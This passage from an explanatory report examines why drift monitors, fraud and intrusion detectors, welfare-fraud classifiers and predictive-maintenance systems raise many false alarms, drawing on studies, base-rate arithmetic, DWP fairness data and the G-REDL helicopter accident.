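where the sum runs over all the bins. The result is 0 if the shares are identical and grows as they move apart. Suppose 50% of payments used to be under €20, 30% between €20 and €100, and 20% above that. If the shares become 40%, 30% and 30%, the PSI is 0.06. If they become 30%, 30% and 40%, it is 0.24. Many firms treat a value above 0.2 as a significant shift. In a companion paper, Solozobov (2026), *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, describes this limit as a habit of the industry with no theoretical basis and no known error rate.

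The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, or KS test, needs no bins. For every value v, it takes the share of events at or below v in each sample, and finds the largest gap between the two shares:

D = max over v of |F_reference(v) − F_recent(v)|

The test then gives the p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least this large if both samples came from the same source. A test "at the 5% level" raises an alarm when the p-value is below 5%.

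A low p-value shows that a difference is probably real, but not whether it is large enough to matter. With 100,000 payments in each sample, a gap of about 0.6 percentage points sets off an alarm at the 5% level. Solozobov cites a study by Eck and colleagues of working supply-chain models, in which every KS test gave a highly significant result but none of the shifts mattered in practice.

### How many drift alarms are false?

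A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm on 5% of the occasions when nothing has changed. Fraud models have many inputs, and teams test them again and again. With 50 inputs tested once a day, the average is

50 × 0.05 = 2.5 false alarms a day

or 75 in a 30-day month. If the inputs are independent of each other, there is a 92% chance of at least one false alarm on any given day (1 − 0.95⁵⁰).

The Bonferroni correction reduces false alarms by dividing the significance level by the number of tests. With 50 inputs, each test uses 0.05 / 50 = 0.001, and the average falls to one false alarm every 20 days. But the tests also become less sensitive. For large samples, the gap D has to be over 40% wider before a KS test raises an alarm.

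*When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) measured false alarms using Adult Income, a public dataset of about 30,000 people with 14 inputs such as age and education. Singh simulated 30 days of monitoring without drift by drawing a random batch from the same data for each day, then counted the days with an alarm. Singh tested batches of 50 to 500 records and ran each setting five times. In a second experiment, Singh gradually raised the ages in the data by 5 to 20 years and counted how often the detectors detected the change.

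Besides PSI and the KS test, Singh tested three detectors that look at all the inputs together. Adversarial validation trains a classifier to tell new records from reference records, and raises an alarm if the classifier does clearly better than chance. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) and least-squares density difference (LSDD) measure the distance between two multivariate distributions. The first four columns of figures give the average number of false-alarm days out of 30. The last column gives the share of days on which the detector flagged the 20-year age shift, with batches of 200.

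| Detector | 50 records | 100 records | 200 records | 500 records | Age shift noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI, limit 0.2 | 30.0 | 29.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 84% |
| KS test | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 90% |
| Adversarial validation | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 46% |
| LSDD | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 74% |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0% |

With 50 records a day, sampling noise made PSI raise a false alarm every day. When nothing has changed, the PSI of an input with ten bins averages roughly 9 divided by the batch size, if the reference sample is large. That is 0.18 for 50 records, close to the limit of 0.2, but only 0.045 for 200. A large bank can easily fill a batch of 200, but a team that monitors each small merchant or new product separately may well have too few records. MMD, by contrast, raised no alarm whether or not the data had changed.

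The study's results on the Bonferroni correction are hard to accept. Singh writes that the correction substantially reduced false alarms, but the detailed tables give the same counts with and without it. The counts for the KS test are also suspiciously low. Fourteen independent tests at an uncorrected 5% level should produce at least one false alarm on about half the days, or some 15 days in 30, but the tables show 0.4 at most. Perhaps the software had corrected both versions. The paper also gives the corrected level as about 0.007, whereas 0.05 / 14 is 0.0036. The general case for the correction is arithmetic and doesn't depend on this study, though the study can't show how much the correction reduces sensitivity, because it gives no detection rates for the corrected tests.

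The experiment also used only one dataset, of census records, with drift in one input. The PSI result should hold on other data, because small batches are noisy in any dataset, but the other detectors may rank differently.

### Watching the scores

Another option is to monitor the model's scores. Each score combines all the inputs into one number, so there is one thing to test instead of 50. Pinto, Sampaio and Bizarro (2019), in *Automatic Model Monitoring for Data Streams*, tried this at Feedzai on 22 million online payments made over seven to eight months. Some were card payments to a transport company in three regions, and the rest were payments to an online shop in two regions.

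The program compares the scores from roughly the latest half day with those from the three days before. It raises an alarm if the difference exceeds the 95th percentile of past differences for the transport company, or the 85th for the shop. It then trains a second model to tell the recent payments from the earlier ones, and lists the 100 payments that best explain the alarm. Operators need this list because they can't tell a popular sale from a fraud attack by the score pattern alone, and they may need to loosen the threshold for a sale but tighten it for an attack.

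The researchers had no record of past incidents to test the alarms against, so they asked data scientists who worked with these payments every day. They mixed 52 reports from real alarms with 48 from quiet periods, when the scores had barely moved. The data scientists rated, from 1 to 5, how sure they were that each report showed a true alarm.

Overall, the experts rated the alarms higher than the quiet periods (p = 0.037). For the online shop alone, they could not reliably tell the two apart (p = 0.37). They also did not see significantly clearer patterns in the alarm reports overall. The difference in ratings became much stronger after they saw an extra chart, but this is weak evidence that the alarms were right, because the program had drawn that chart from the same signal that triggered the alarms.

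Pinto and colleagues think the problem with the shop came from a new fraud model, which was released partway through the period and changed the normal pattern of scores. The lower limit suited the period after the release but probably produced many false alarms before it. Any team that updates its models often will have this problem, since a planned release changes the scores just as an attack can. The trial also did not measure how many real attacks raised no alarm, which is what matters most to a bank.

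### Changes that leave the inputs alone

Monitors that compare inputs or scores can miss concept drift completely. As long as the overall mix of payments stays the same, a fixed model produces the same mix of scores, so there is no change for them to detect.

Solozobov confirmed this on 1.37 million loans from the lender Lending Club, covering 11 years. The experiment tracked four signals: the PSI of the inputs, the PSI of the scores, and two measures of prediction confidence. The signals moved when Solozobov artificially changed the inputs, but none of the four moved at all in any period when only the outcomes were changed. Solozobov's companion study used the IEEE-CIS fraud dataset with simulated label delays of 30 to 180 days. The combined signals caught every change that affected the inputs and missed the one that affected only the outcomes.

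The zeros follow from how the signals work, so they are more a check on the mathematics than a discovery. But they rule out filling the gap with a cleverer combination of the same signals. The loan data also showed the reverse problem. Ordinary changes over the years pushed the combined warning score to its maximum in later periods, even without artificial damage.

Thieves usually change the inputs when they change their methods, but fraud is so rare that the change hardly shows. Suppose 0.2% of payments are fraudulent and every thief switches from one price range to another, where each range held 10% of all payments. The shares become 9.8% and 10.2%, and the PSI is 0.00008, or 1/2,500 of the usual limit. This switch could make a fraud model useless without setting off the input monitor, yet a harmless change among honest customers, who make the other 99.8% of payments, can easily set it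 off.

Confidence-based performance estimation uses the model's own probabilities to estimate its accuracy. If a model gives each of ten blocked payments a 90% chance of being fraud, nine are expected to be fraudulent and one legitimate, so the estimated precision is 90%. This works as long as the probabilities are right. After concept drift they are wrong, and Solozobov notes that the estimate is then typically too high.

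Other signals are less circular and can give an early hint of trouble. A team can run a second model alongside the first and track how often they disagree, or track the share of payments that the system rejects. But two models trained on the same old data may make the same mistakes, and a slow change in the rejection rate can stay within normal limits for a long time.

### What teams monitor in practice

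Leest and colleagues held seven focus groups, drawn from six organisations in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and e-commerce. Six of the groups tracked statistics on their models' predictions, such as the share of cases flagged, and five tracked the inputs. Only four tracked outcomes such as prevented losses or customer satisfaction, partly because feedback arrived late and partly because teams early in building their monitoring prioritised model development over experiments on live traffic.

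Two groups complained that broad monitoring produced many false positives. One of them had started to act only when several signals changed together, for example when an input had more missing values than usual and the predictions also shifted. Five groups still relied on people to notice wrong results. "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool", said one participant, whose team heard about unexpected output when somebody in the company spotted it. There were only seven groups, so these numbers can't show how common each practice is.

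A wider review by Naveed and colleagues is consistent with this. It covered 94 sources on monitoring, including research papers, preprints and the websites of 39 tools. Input drift and prediction drift were among the properties monitored most often, while concept drift was monitored least often, in only two sources. Fifteen sources reported missing or late labels as a problem, and eight offered ways to deal with it, mostly substitute signals. Because many of the sources are tool websites, the counts partly reflect what vendors sell. Of the 78 sources that present a monitoring method or tool, 45 report no formal evaluation and nine report a test in live production.

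## Why are most alarms false, and what does that do to the people who answer them?

Drift monitors raise false alarms because, on most days, nothing has changed. Fraud and intrusion detectors have the same problem on a larger scale, since almost every event they score is harmless.

### The base-rate calculation

Let π be the base rate, r the recall and f the false positive rate. Out of N events, Nπ are harmful, and the system flags Nπr of them. The other N(1 − π) are harmless, and it flags N(1 − π)f of those. Precision is the number of true alarms divided by the number of all alarms, and N cancels out:

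precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Suppose a bank handles 1,000,000 payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Its system flags 90% of the fraudulent payments (its recall) and 1% of the honest ones (its false positive rate). It therefore raises 0.90 × 1,000 = 900 true alarms and 0.01 × 999,000 = 9,990 false ones. Its precision, the share of alarms that are true, is 900 / 10,890, or 8.3%, so investigators deal with about 11 honest payments for every fraudulent one.

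If fraud then falls by half and nothing else changes, there are 450 true alarms and 9,995 false ones, and precision drops to 4.3%. The model separates fraud from honest payments as well as before, but investigators check nearly as many alarms and find half as much fraud. A bank that drives thieves away should expect this drop in precision, which doesn't prove that the model has decayed.

Catching more of the fraud barely improves precision. In the first example, even perfect recall would raise it only to 9.1%. Cutting the false positive rate instead, from 1% to 0.1% (the rate Stripe reports for Radar's blocks), would raise precision to 47%. Radar faces about the same base rate, so if its recall were 90%, slightly more than half of the payments it blocks would come from honest customers.

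Stefan Axelsson made this argument for computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). His example was a network that produces a million log records a day, of which 20 belong to attacks. A detector that catches all 20 and wrongly flags one harmless record in 100,000 raises about 10 false alarms a day, so two thirds of its alarms are true. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, it raises about 1,000 false alarms and only 2% are true. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate limits an intrusion detector more than its ability to recognise attacks does.

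A system with low precision can still save more money than it costs. If each check in the bank example costs €5 and each fraud caught saves €150, the bank spends €54,450 to save €135,000. But this calculation leaves out the time honest customers lose to false alarms, and it holds only if investigators check the 10,000th alarm as carefully as the first.

### Four years of alerts at a supercomputing centre

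*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, provides unusually detailed measurements of network security alarms in practice. It studies the security operations centre at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, a nine-member team that watches the organisation's network and responds to attacks. The team looks after thousands of servers and more than 17,000 users.

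Between April 2018 and July 2022, with a gap of a few months in 2020, the centre's network monitor raised 115.6 million alerts. The alerts came from predefined rules, not a learned model. One rule, for example, fires when a machine contacts an unusually large number of others within seconds. The monitor averaged about 135,000 alerts a day until August 2020 and about 25,000 a day from December 2020, by which time the team had tuned its rules.

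The researchers sorted the 14.4 million alerts of the later period by cause:

| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack attempts | 3,948,645 | 27% |
| Benign triggers | 7,057,012 | 49% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 24% |

The 27% is a minimum because the researchers counted only attempts that the centre's automatic blocking had stopped. The unknown alerts may include more attempts, plain errors and some successful attacks that the team missed.

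Precision here is about 0.01% if only successful attacks count as harmful, and at least 27% if failed attempts count too. Most of the failed attempts were outsiders scanning the network for weak points. This happens constantly to any machine on the internet, and an analyst can do little about each scan.

The 0.01% is also a weaker guide to attacks than it seems, because a single break-in appears to account for nearly all of the 1,114 alerts. In November 2021, an intruder got into a database through an account that had no password, and two minutes later began using the server to scan other machines. The break-in set off 1,101 alerts. A quieter attack may produce very few alerts or none. The network alerts could not reveal four of the 11 successful attacks that the centre investigated during the four years. Other tools, such as software on the servers, may have raised alerts that the researchers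 didn't have.

Even in the noisy case, an analyst didn't cut off the server until 07:11, though the first alert came at 03:44, two minutes after the break-in. The same attacker had scanned the network on five days about a month earlier. Each scan had raised an alert, but none of the alerts stood out.

From 2020, the centre automatically blocked the addresses behind some alerts, which dealt with 45% of the total and left about 13,800 a day. If all nine team members worked an eight-hour shift every day and did nothing else, they would have about 19 seconds for each alert. The blocking also had false positives. About 39% of the alerts it handled were benign triggers, such as scans by security companies. The most persistent apparent attacker, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a team member had set up to test the blocking and had not documented.

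All this evidence comes from one research centre, which deliberately keeps parts of its network open to scientists around the world. A company with a strict firewall would probably see fewer scans, so the shares may be different there.

### What analysts mean by a false positive

*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven security operations centres. Of the survey respondents, 14 agreed that their tools often raised alarms when there was no security event, and two disagreed. Twelve found the number of alerts overwhelming, and four did not. The study collected opinions, so the 99% in its title is not a measured rate.

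The interviewees separated two kinds of harmless alert. They used "false alarm" for an alert with no real security event behind it, such as one set off by a rule written too loosely. But they said most of their supposed false positives were benign triggers, such as a warning about an outdated version of Java that the organisation keeps because an old program needs it.

This may explain a puzzling finding from 2019, when Kokulu and colleagues interviewed 18 members of security operations centres who did not regard false positives as a major problem. If they counted only alerts that fired in error, and not the far more numerous benign triggers, they could complain about the volume of alerts and still say that false positives were rare. Alahmadi and colleagues set out to investigate the apparent contradiction, but they interviewed different people at different centres, so the explanation is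 plausible but unproven.

A better rule or model can remove false alarms, but to remove a benign trigger, someone has to tell the system a fact about the organisation, such as which computer runs the nightly backup, and keep that fact up to date. Training on other companies' attacks would not supply it. Interviewees therefore asked for alarms with more context, and 18 of the 20 people surveyed thought a human had to take part in the first analysis of an alert.

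### Twelve analysts and six cases

*Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) tested how well 12 full-time analysts at one security operations centre in the German-speaking part of Europe could tell true alarms from false ones. The six test cases came from the centre's recent records, and four were false alarms and two were real threats. The analysts used their normal tools and had 30 minutes to judge all six cases and write down their reasons.

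The analysts made the correct decision in 60 of 72 cases (83%), but they correctly explained what had caused the alert in only 22 of those 60. In one case, 11 analysts rightly judged that some traffic from software developers was harmless, but only one could say why. Some told the researchers that the traffic had simply felt normal.

Analysts also mistook real threats for harmless events. They did so in four of the 24 decisions on the two real threats, while 19 decisions were correct and one was left blank. One analyst, who finished in 18 minutes, explained a decision by writing that the system had prevented the action, so all was well.

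Analysts often complained of missing information, but nearly everything they asked for was in the logs or in the centre's database of machines. Three analysts who did well had different professional backgrounds, but all compared several log fields and checked them against that database. Confidence and years of experience did not predict good explanations.

A person can make a sound judgement without being able to explain it, especially in five minutes, so the correct decisions weren't necessarily luck, even though there were few good explanations. But unexplained decisions are harder to learn from. If an analyst closes an alert because it feels normal, nobody can turn that into a rule that prevents the next hundred alerts like it, and a colleague can't check whether the feeling was right.

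Even the researchers were not always sure whether an alarm was false. They classed a large volume of Windows connection checks as a trivial false alarm, but in a footnote they wrote that the machine should never have produced such traffic and called it a true alarm. A training set would label the alarm simply as true or false, with no record of this doubt.

The exercise also differed from daily work in that it had only six cases, and a third of them were real threats. It tested judgement under time pressure, but not how that judgement changes after thousands of false alerts.

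### Alarm fatigue

Alarm fatigue is the tendency to respond more slowly, or not at all, after many alarms that needed no response. The best-known example in security is the theft of customers' card data from the American retailer Target in 2013. Alahmadi and colleagues recount that a newly installed $1.6 million detection system flagged the malware and that Target's team in Bangalore passed the alarm on to Minneapolis, where staff took no action. The system could have deleted the malware automatically, but staff had switched that function off. The researchers suggest that earlier false alarms had made the staff sceptical, which is likely but can't be established from one incident.

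Many published figures come from companies that sell alert-handling software. For its *State of Threat Detection* (2023), the security company Vectra AI surveyed 2,000 analysts and reported that teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and could not deal with 67% of them. These are respondents' estimates, which nobody compared with logs, and they don't distinguish between skipping a familiar harmless alert and missing a break-in.

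Hospitals have better measurements, because researchers can film nurses at work, as Bonafide and colleagues did at a children's hospital for *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time in a Children's Hospital* (2015). Bedside monitors raise an alarm when a reading such as the heart rate crosses a fixed limit. Of the alarms about a patient's condition, 99% needed no action on the ordinary ward, as did 87% in intensive care. Nurses took longer to respond to an alarm when more alarms that needed no action had sounded in the previous two hours. The study was observational, and nurses may also have responded slowly because they were busier on shifts with many alarms.

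Ancker and colleagues found a similar result in *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue in a Clinical Decision Support System* (2017), which examined how primary care clinicians responded to automatic reminders on their computers. Acceptance fell by 30% with each additional reminder during a patient's visit. It also fell as the share of repeated reminders rose, which suggests that clinicians were partly reacting to how little they learned from the reminders.

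False alarms do not always have this effect. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens and colleagues, 2009) analysed about 500 warnings to American air traffic controllers that two aircraft were getting too close, nearly half of which were false. Controllers at centres with more false warnings ignored more warnings overall, but they did not ignore more of the true ones or respond to them more slowly. Controllers can see the aircraft on their screens and often act before the warning comes, so they use the alarm as a backup, whereas a fraud investigator or network analyst usually has no reason to look at an event until an alarm flags it.

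There is less direct evidence from security teams. At the supercomputing centre, Yang and colleagues found that attacks began on all days of the week and more often outside working hours, but staff discovered most of them during working hours, with a peak between 8 and 10 in the morning. Discoveries were most common on Mondays and least common on Sundays. This pattern points to a shortage of staff at night and at weekends, which is a different problem from fatigue. Hiring more people would help with the shortage, but they would get just as tired of alerts that are nearly always harmless.

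### When the false alarm is a benefit claim

In welfare systems, the person flagged bears more of the burden of a false positive. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has run two scoring systems whose results are partly public.

The older one concerns Housing Benefit, which helps people on low incomes pay their rent. DWP's risk model scores claims, and local councils review those with the highest scores. Runnymede Borough Council's *Housing Benefit accuracy* explains that each council receives its share of a list of the 400,000 riskiest cases in the country. Councils look for changes in circumstances that claimants have not reported, which may be an honest oversight. In 2025 DWP said its model for Universal Credit advances, discussed below, was its only machine learning model in live use at scale, so it apparently does not regard the Housing Benefit model as machine learning.

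In a pilot of a DWP algorithm that flags possible benefit fraud and error, people were receiving the wrong amount in two out of three of the high-risk cases reviewed. After three years of full use, the figure was one in three, according to data obtained by the campaign group Big Brother Watch and published in *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024). The group put the cost of the unnecessary checks at about £4.4 million.

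A precision of one in three is four times that of the bank in the first example. It was still half the precision DWP had used to justify the system, and each false positive meant a review of a household's finances rather than a phone call about a purchase. Part of the decline may come from the way councils choose cases. In its *Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Initiative frequently asked questions*, DWP tells councils that have fewer high-risk cases than their funding covers to consider reviewing those with the next highest scores. Councils that do this lower the score threshold to match their funding, which normally reduces precision.

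The same thing seems to have happened with reviews of Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. DWP picks these cases mostly with simple rules. According to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), staff completed 25,000 reviews in 2022–23, 202,000 in 2023–24 and 924,000 in 2024–25. The share of reviews that found an error fell from 32% to 24% and then to 20%.

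In a separate random sample of claims, 24% contained an error, which would mean the rules do worse than picking claims at random. DWP replied that the comparison is unfair, because the random sample counts errors as small as 10p while the reviews look for larger ones. Its own analysis estimated that the rules find errors about 12 percentage points more often than untargeted checks would. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reported that in 2026 DWP was testing a machine learning model to help choose the cases.

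The second scoring system is a learned model. New claimants who cannot wait for their first Universal Credit payment can ask for an advance, which they later repay. Since May 2022, DWP has used a classifier trained on past requests to estimate the probability that a new one is fraudulent. If the score is above a threshold, the system pauses the payment and sends the request to a caseworker, who decides whether to pay. Caseworkers are not told the score or that the model referred the request, and they also receive some randomly chosen low-risk requests. These measures should keep them from simply agreeing with the model, and the random requests also provide some labels for requests that the model would have passed. The median delay for a legitimate request is one day.

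DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), reports that the model is 2.9 times as effective at finding fraud as a control group. The assessment describes this group as a combination of random samples of high-risk and low-risk requests in equal proportions. Even if none of the low-risk requests were fraudulent, the fraud rate in the group would be half the rate among high-risk requests, so the model could appear at most twice as effective. Either DWP reweighted the sample to match the real mix of requests, or the description is wrong.

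If DWP did reweight it, 2.9 is the model's precision divided by the base rate. DWP has published neither number, but it estimates fraud and error at between £0 and £60 million out of £0.8 billion in advances, or at most 7.5% by value. If 7.5% of requests were also fraudulent, precision would be 2.9 × 7.5%, or about 22%. Even at this upper estimate, nearly four in five flagged requests would be legitimate. DWP's entry in the government's register of algorithms is also called *Universal Credit Advances Model*. In it, DWP withholds the number of requests involved, saying the number could help fraudsters.

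The direct savings are small. The National Audit Office gives DWP's estimate as £4.4 million over the three years to March 2025, and DWP cannot separate the model's cost from its other spending on data analysis. Schofield (2025), the department's most senior official, told Parliament in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* that in three years staff had rejected about 7,000 requests flagged by the model. The estimated saving is roughly £630 per rejection. Trendall (2026) points out in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* that the rejections are less than 0.2% of requests.

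Fraud on advances had once been much larger, with about 100,000 false claims worth £100 million to £150 million in 18 months. DWP partly credits the model with reducing it, along with other controls. The checks may have deterred some fraudsters, which a count of rejections would miss. But Schofield also told Parliament that DWP has no formal programme of random checks to measure what share of requests is fraudulent. Its estimates of fraud were £20 million to £85 million for 2021–22, before the model's launch, and £0 to £60 million for 2024–25. These ranges overlap too much to show how far fraud fell, let alone how much of any fall was due to the model.

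The fairness assessment compares groups by how often the model referred their requests and how often caseworkers then rejected a referred request as fraudulent. A value of 1 means no difference from the comparison group.

| Group | Compared with | Relative chance of referral | Relative chance that a referral is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
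| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Reported an illness | No illness reported | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The model fails most clearly for people aged 55 to 65, because it refers them far more often than people aged 35 to 44 and is right far less often. Suppose it refers 100 of every 10,000 requests from the younger group, and 20 of these are fraudulent. The table then implies that it refers 280 of every 10,000 requests from the older group, of which about 32 are fraudulent. It therefore holds up about 248 legitimate requests from the older group, compared with 80 from the younger. The figures for people over 65 are even more extreme, but they come from only 0.1% of the data.

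It is harder to judge whether the model treated nationalities fairly, because the answer depends on whether one looks at the people flagged or at everyone who applied honestly. Referrals of non-UK nationals were correct about as often as those of UK nationals, so each one was no more likely to waste a caseworker's time. But the model referred non-UK nationals at more than twice the rate, so honest non-UK applicants were also more than twice as likely to face a delay and a request for documents.

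The Independent Monitoring Authority, which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, closed its inquiry in August 2026. In *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), it accepted DWP's assurance that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. A model that doesn't use nationality can still treat nationalities differently if its other inputs are related to nationality.

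DWP concluded that there was minimal concern about discrimination, but it promised to retrain the model because of the results for age and nationality. Of the nine characteristics protected by equality law, DWP could test only age, because too few of the people referred had answered its optional questions about the others, such as race and disability.

### Why research results looked better

Research from the 2010s might have led readers to expect far fewer false alarms, partly because many test datasets contained far too many anomalies. In *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks Are Flawed and Are Creating the Illusion of Progress* (2021), Wu and Keogh examined popular collections of sensor and computer readings, including some from NASA and Yahoo. In a few of the NASA series, more than half of the test readings belonged to an anomaly. When half of the readings are anomalous, a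 detector with the bank's 90% recall and 1% false positive rate has a precision of 98.9%, compared with 8.3% at the bank.

Wu and Keogh also found that a single line of code, such as a rule that flags any jump above a certain size, could detect the anomalies in most of the Yahoo series. Some labels were wrong. In other series the anomaly usually came near the end, because the machine had run until it failed, so a program could do well by always guessing a point near the end.

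A lenient scoring rule called "point adjustment" made the results look even better. If a detector flags any one reading within an anomaly, the rule gives it credit for all of them. Researchers adopted the rule because one alert is enough to make an engineer look, but it multiplies the count of true alarms without changing the count of false ones.

Suppose a test has 10,000 readings, including five anomalies of 100 readings each, and a program flags 3% of all readings at random. It flags about 15 of the 500 anomalous readings and 285 of the 9,500 normal ones, which gives a precision of 5%, a recall of 3% and an F1 score, which combines the two, of 0.04. Point adjustment counts every reading in an anomaly as detected if at least one is flagged. The chance of that happening for a given anomaly is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or 95%, so the program is credited with about 476 anomalous readings. Its precision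 rises to 63%, its recall to 95% and its F1 score to 0.75. Kim and colleagues showed in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2022) that random scores could match or beat published methods in this way.

Newer benchmarks fix part of this problem. For *The Elephant in the Room* (2024), Liu and Paparrizos checked existing collections for faulty labels and unrealistic series, kept 1,070 series from 40 datasets, and replaced point adjustment with stricter measures. In their tests, simple statistical methods often did better than complex neural networks. *TAB* (2025), by Qiu and colleagues, runs many kinds of detector through the same procedure on 1,635 single-variable series and 29 datasets with several variables, so researchers who use it can't pick the scoring method that makes their own detector look best.

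Benchmarks still mostly fail to reproduce the low base rate of anomalies in real operations. Measures built on precision and recall need at least one anomaly in a series, so these tests include few of the months in which nothing happens and every alarm is false. The labels are also too simple for security work. Yang and colleagues knew of no public dataset that separates benign triggers and failed attempts from other traffic, though these two categories made up at least three quarters of the alerts at the supercomputing centre. A detector can therefore do well on a benchmark and still swamp its users with false alarms. Before buying one, they would learn more by counting its false alarms per day on their own data.

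## Why do systems that predict machine breakdowns miss some and cry wolf on others?

Serious machine faults are rare, so predictive maintenance has the same base-rate problem as fraud detection, but with far fewer past cases to learn from. For example, a helicopter operator may never see the same gear fail twice.

### From a sensor reading to a warning

Suppose a sensor records the temperature of a pump's bearing every minute. Across healthy pumps of this type, the temperature averages 60°C with a standard deviation of 4°C. An engineer might set the threshold three standard deviations above the average, at 72°C. If healthy temperatures follow a bell curve, about 0.13% of readings will exceed 72°C by chance, which is about two a day per pump. Many systems therefore wait for several abnormal readings close together before raising an alert. For example, the learned system that the CAA tested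 on helicopters initially raised an alert only when three of the last four scores were beyond its threshold.

Vibration data needs more preparation because a gearbox has many gears turning at different speeds, and an accelerometer, a sensor that measures vibration, picks up all of them at once. To isolate one gear, the software averages the signal over many turns of that gear's shaft. Vibration in step with the shaft remains, while most of the rest cancels out. The software then reduces the signal to a few numbers called condition indicators, such as its total energy or the strength of the vibration from the meshing teeth.

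A system that checks each indicator against its own threshold can miss an unusual combination of readings. A bearing temperature of 70°C may be normal in a pump at full load but suspicious in an idling one, and a 72°C limit would flag neither. A model that learns which combinations of readings are normal can tell the two cases apart.

In 2002, vibration monitoring missed a cracked gear. Several indicators had been changing, but none clearly stood out from the rest of the fleet. When GE Aviation later ran its learned model on the old recordings, the combined score became clearly abnormal about 40 hours before the gearbox was removed, according to the CAA. This crack was one reason for the project, so the developers knew about it from the start and the result is not an independent test.

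### What makes machine faults hard to learn

A model of healthy machines needs no examples of failure, so in principle it can detect a new kind of fault, but only if the fault changes the indicators. If a crack leaves them all in their normal range, no model built on those indicators will find it.

Healthy machines can also look abnormal when their work changes. *Towards Differentiating Between Failures and Domain Shifts in Industrial Data Streams* (Wojak-Strzelecka, Bobek and colleagues, 2024) studies a mill that rolls steel into thinner sheets, using data from a simulator based on real measurements. When the mill starts on a new product, its sensor readings shift much as they would in a breakdown. A model that adapts quickly to new products avoids these false alarms, but it may also adapt to a real failure and treat it as normal. The paper's method detects the shift automatically and shows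 an engineer how the model's use of each sensor has changed. The engineer then decides whether the cause is a failure or a new product.

Sensors fail too, often more frequently than the machines they monitor. GE Aviation's software normally discards the most suspicious 1% or 2% of its training data, but the developers chose 8% for the helicopter data because many sensors and cables were faulty.

Repairs also make it hard to tell whether a warning was correct. Suppose a system gives 100 warnings, the operator replaces the gearbox each time, and none of the 100 gearboxes fails in flight. If the operator counts a warning as correct only when a failure follows, the system's precision is 0%. If the operator counts every replacement as a failure prevented, it is 100%. Neither figure measures how good the warnings were, because of the selective labels problem: once a gearbox is replaced, the operator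 can't observe whether it would have failed in flight.

A workshop can supply the missing label by taking the old gearbox apart and describing what it finds in a strip report. These reports often don't reach the people who run the monitoring. During the CAA's trials, Bristow Helicopters rejected gearboxes for abnormal vibration or metal in the oil but could not obtain a strip report for any of them.

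### The loss of G-REDL

On 1 April 2009, a Super Puma helicopter registered G-REDL was flying from a North Sea oil platform to Aberdeen when its main gearbox broke apart. The main rotor came off, and all 16 people on board died. In *Report on the accident to Aerospatiale (Eurocopter) AS332 L2 Super Puma*, Jarvis and Sleight (2011), inspectors at the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), traced the accident to a fatigue crack in a planet gear. The gear was one of eight that circle a central gear in the epicyclic module, the upper part of the gearbox.

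G-REDL's monitoring used fixed rules, not machine learning. Magnetic chip detectors in the oil caught steel particles, and a particle about 2.3 mm long could close a circuit by bridging two contacts. If the circuit stayed closed for 15 seconds, the system recorded a warning. A computer also compared vibration indicators with fixed thresholds, but only 18 of the 98 indicators for the epicyclic module had thresholds, and none of those 18 covered bearings. The crack probably began on the inner surface of the planet gear, where the rollers of its bearing run.

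The epicyclic chip detector recorded 667 warnings on 24 March, but nobody saw them. The memory card had probably filled up, and the ground computer showed no alerts from a card that had not closed properly. The next morning's data produced an alert. When the helicopter returned from its second set of flights that day, engineers inspected the detectors and found no particles. The data from those flights showed 94 more warnings, so an engineer looked again and found one particle, 2.88 mm long and 0.8 mm wide. The investigators could not explain the repeated warnings.

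The engineer did not think the particle was unusual. Staff had replaced the rotor head on 1 March, and the same work had left magnetic particles in other helicopters. Even so, the operator began planning to replace the gearbox. The vibration data also showed an abnormal trend on a different gear, so the engineers thought the problem was complicated and called the manufacturer.

The two sides later remembered the conversation differently. The manufacturer's specialist believed that the engineers had found several particles in the main module, a different part of the gearbox. The manufacturer then emailed them a recommended procedure for identifying particles. The engineers assumed that this procedure was all they had to do, and did not consult the maintenance manual's instructions for a particle on the epicyclic detector, which required them to remove the epicyclic module and check a ring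 of magnets below it for more debris.

The identification procedure had written descriptions but no pictures. The engineers concluded that the particle was silver or cadmium plating, which the procedure described as unimportant, and the operator cancelled the gearbox replacement. But the particle had come from the gear that failed 36 flying hours later. The official summary, the AAIB's *Aircraft Accident Report 2/2011* (2011), calls the particle the only indication of the impending failure.

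The abnormal vibration trend turned out to be an error in the ground computer. Jarvis and Sleight thought that if the engineers had found only the particle, they would probably have followed the right instructions without calling the manufacturer. If they were right, the false vibration alarm made it harder for the engineers to recognise the particle as a real warning.

### Why later checks found nothing

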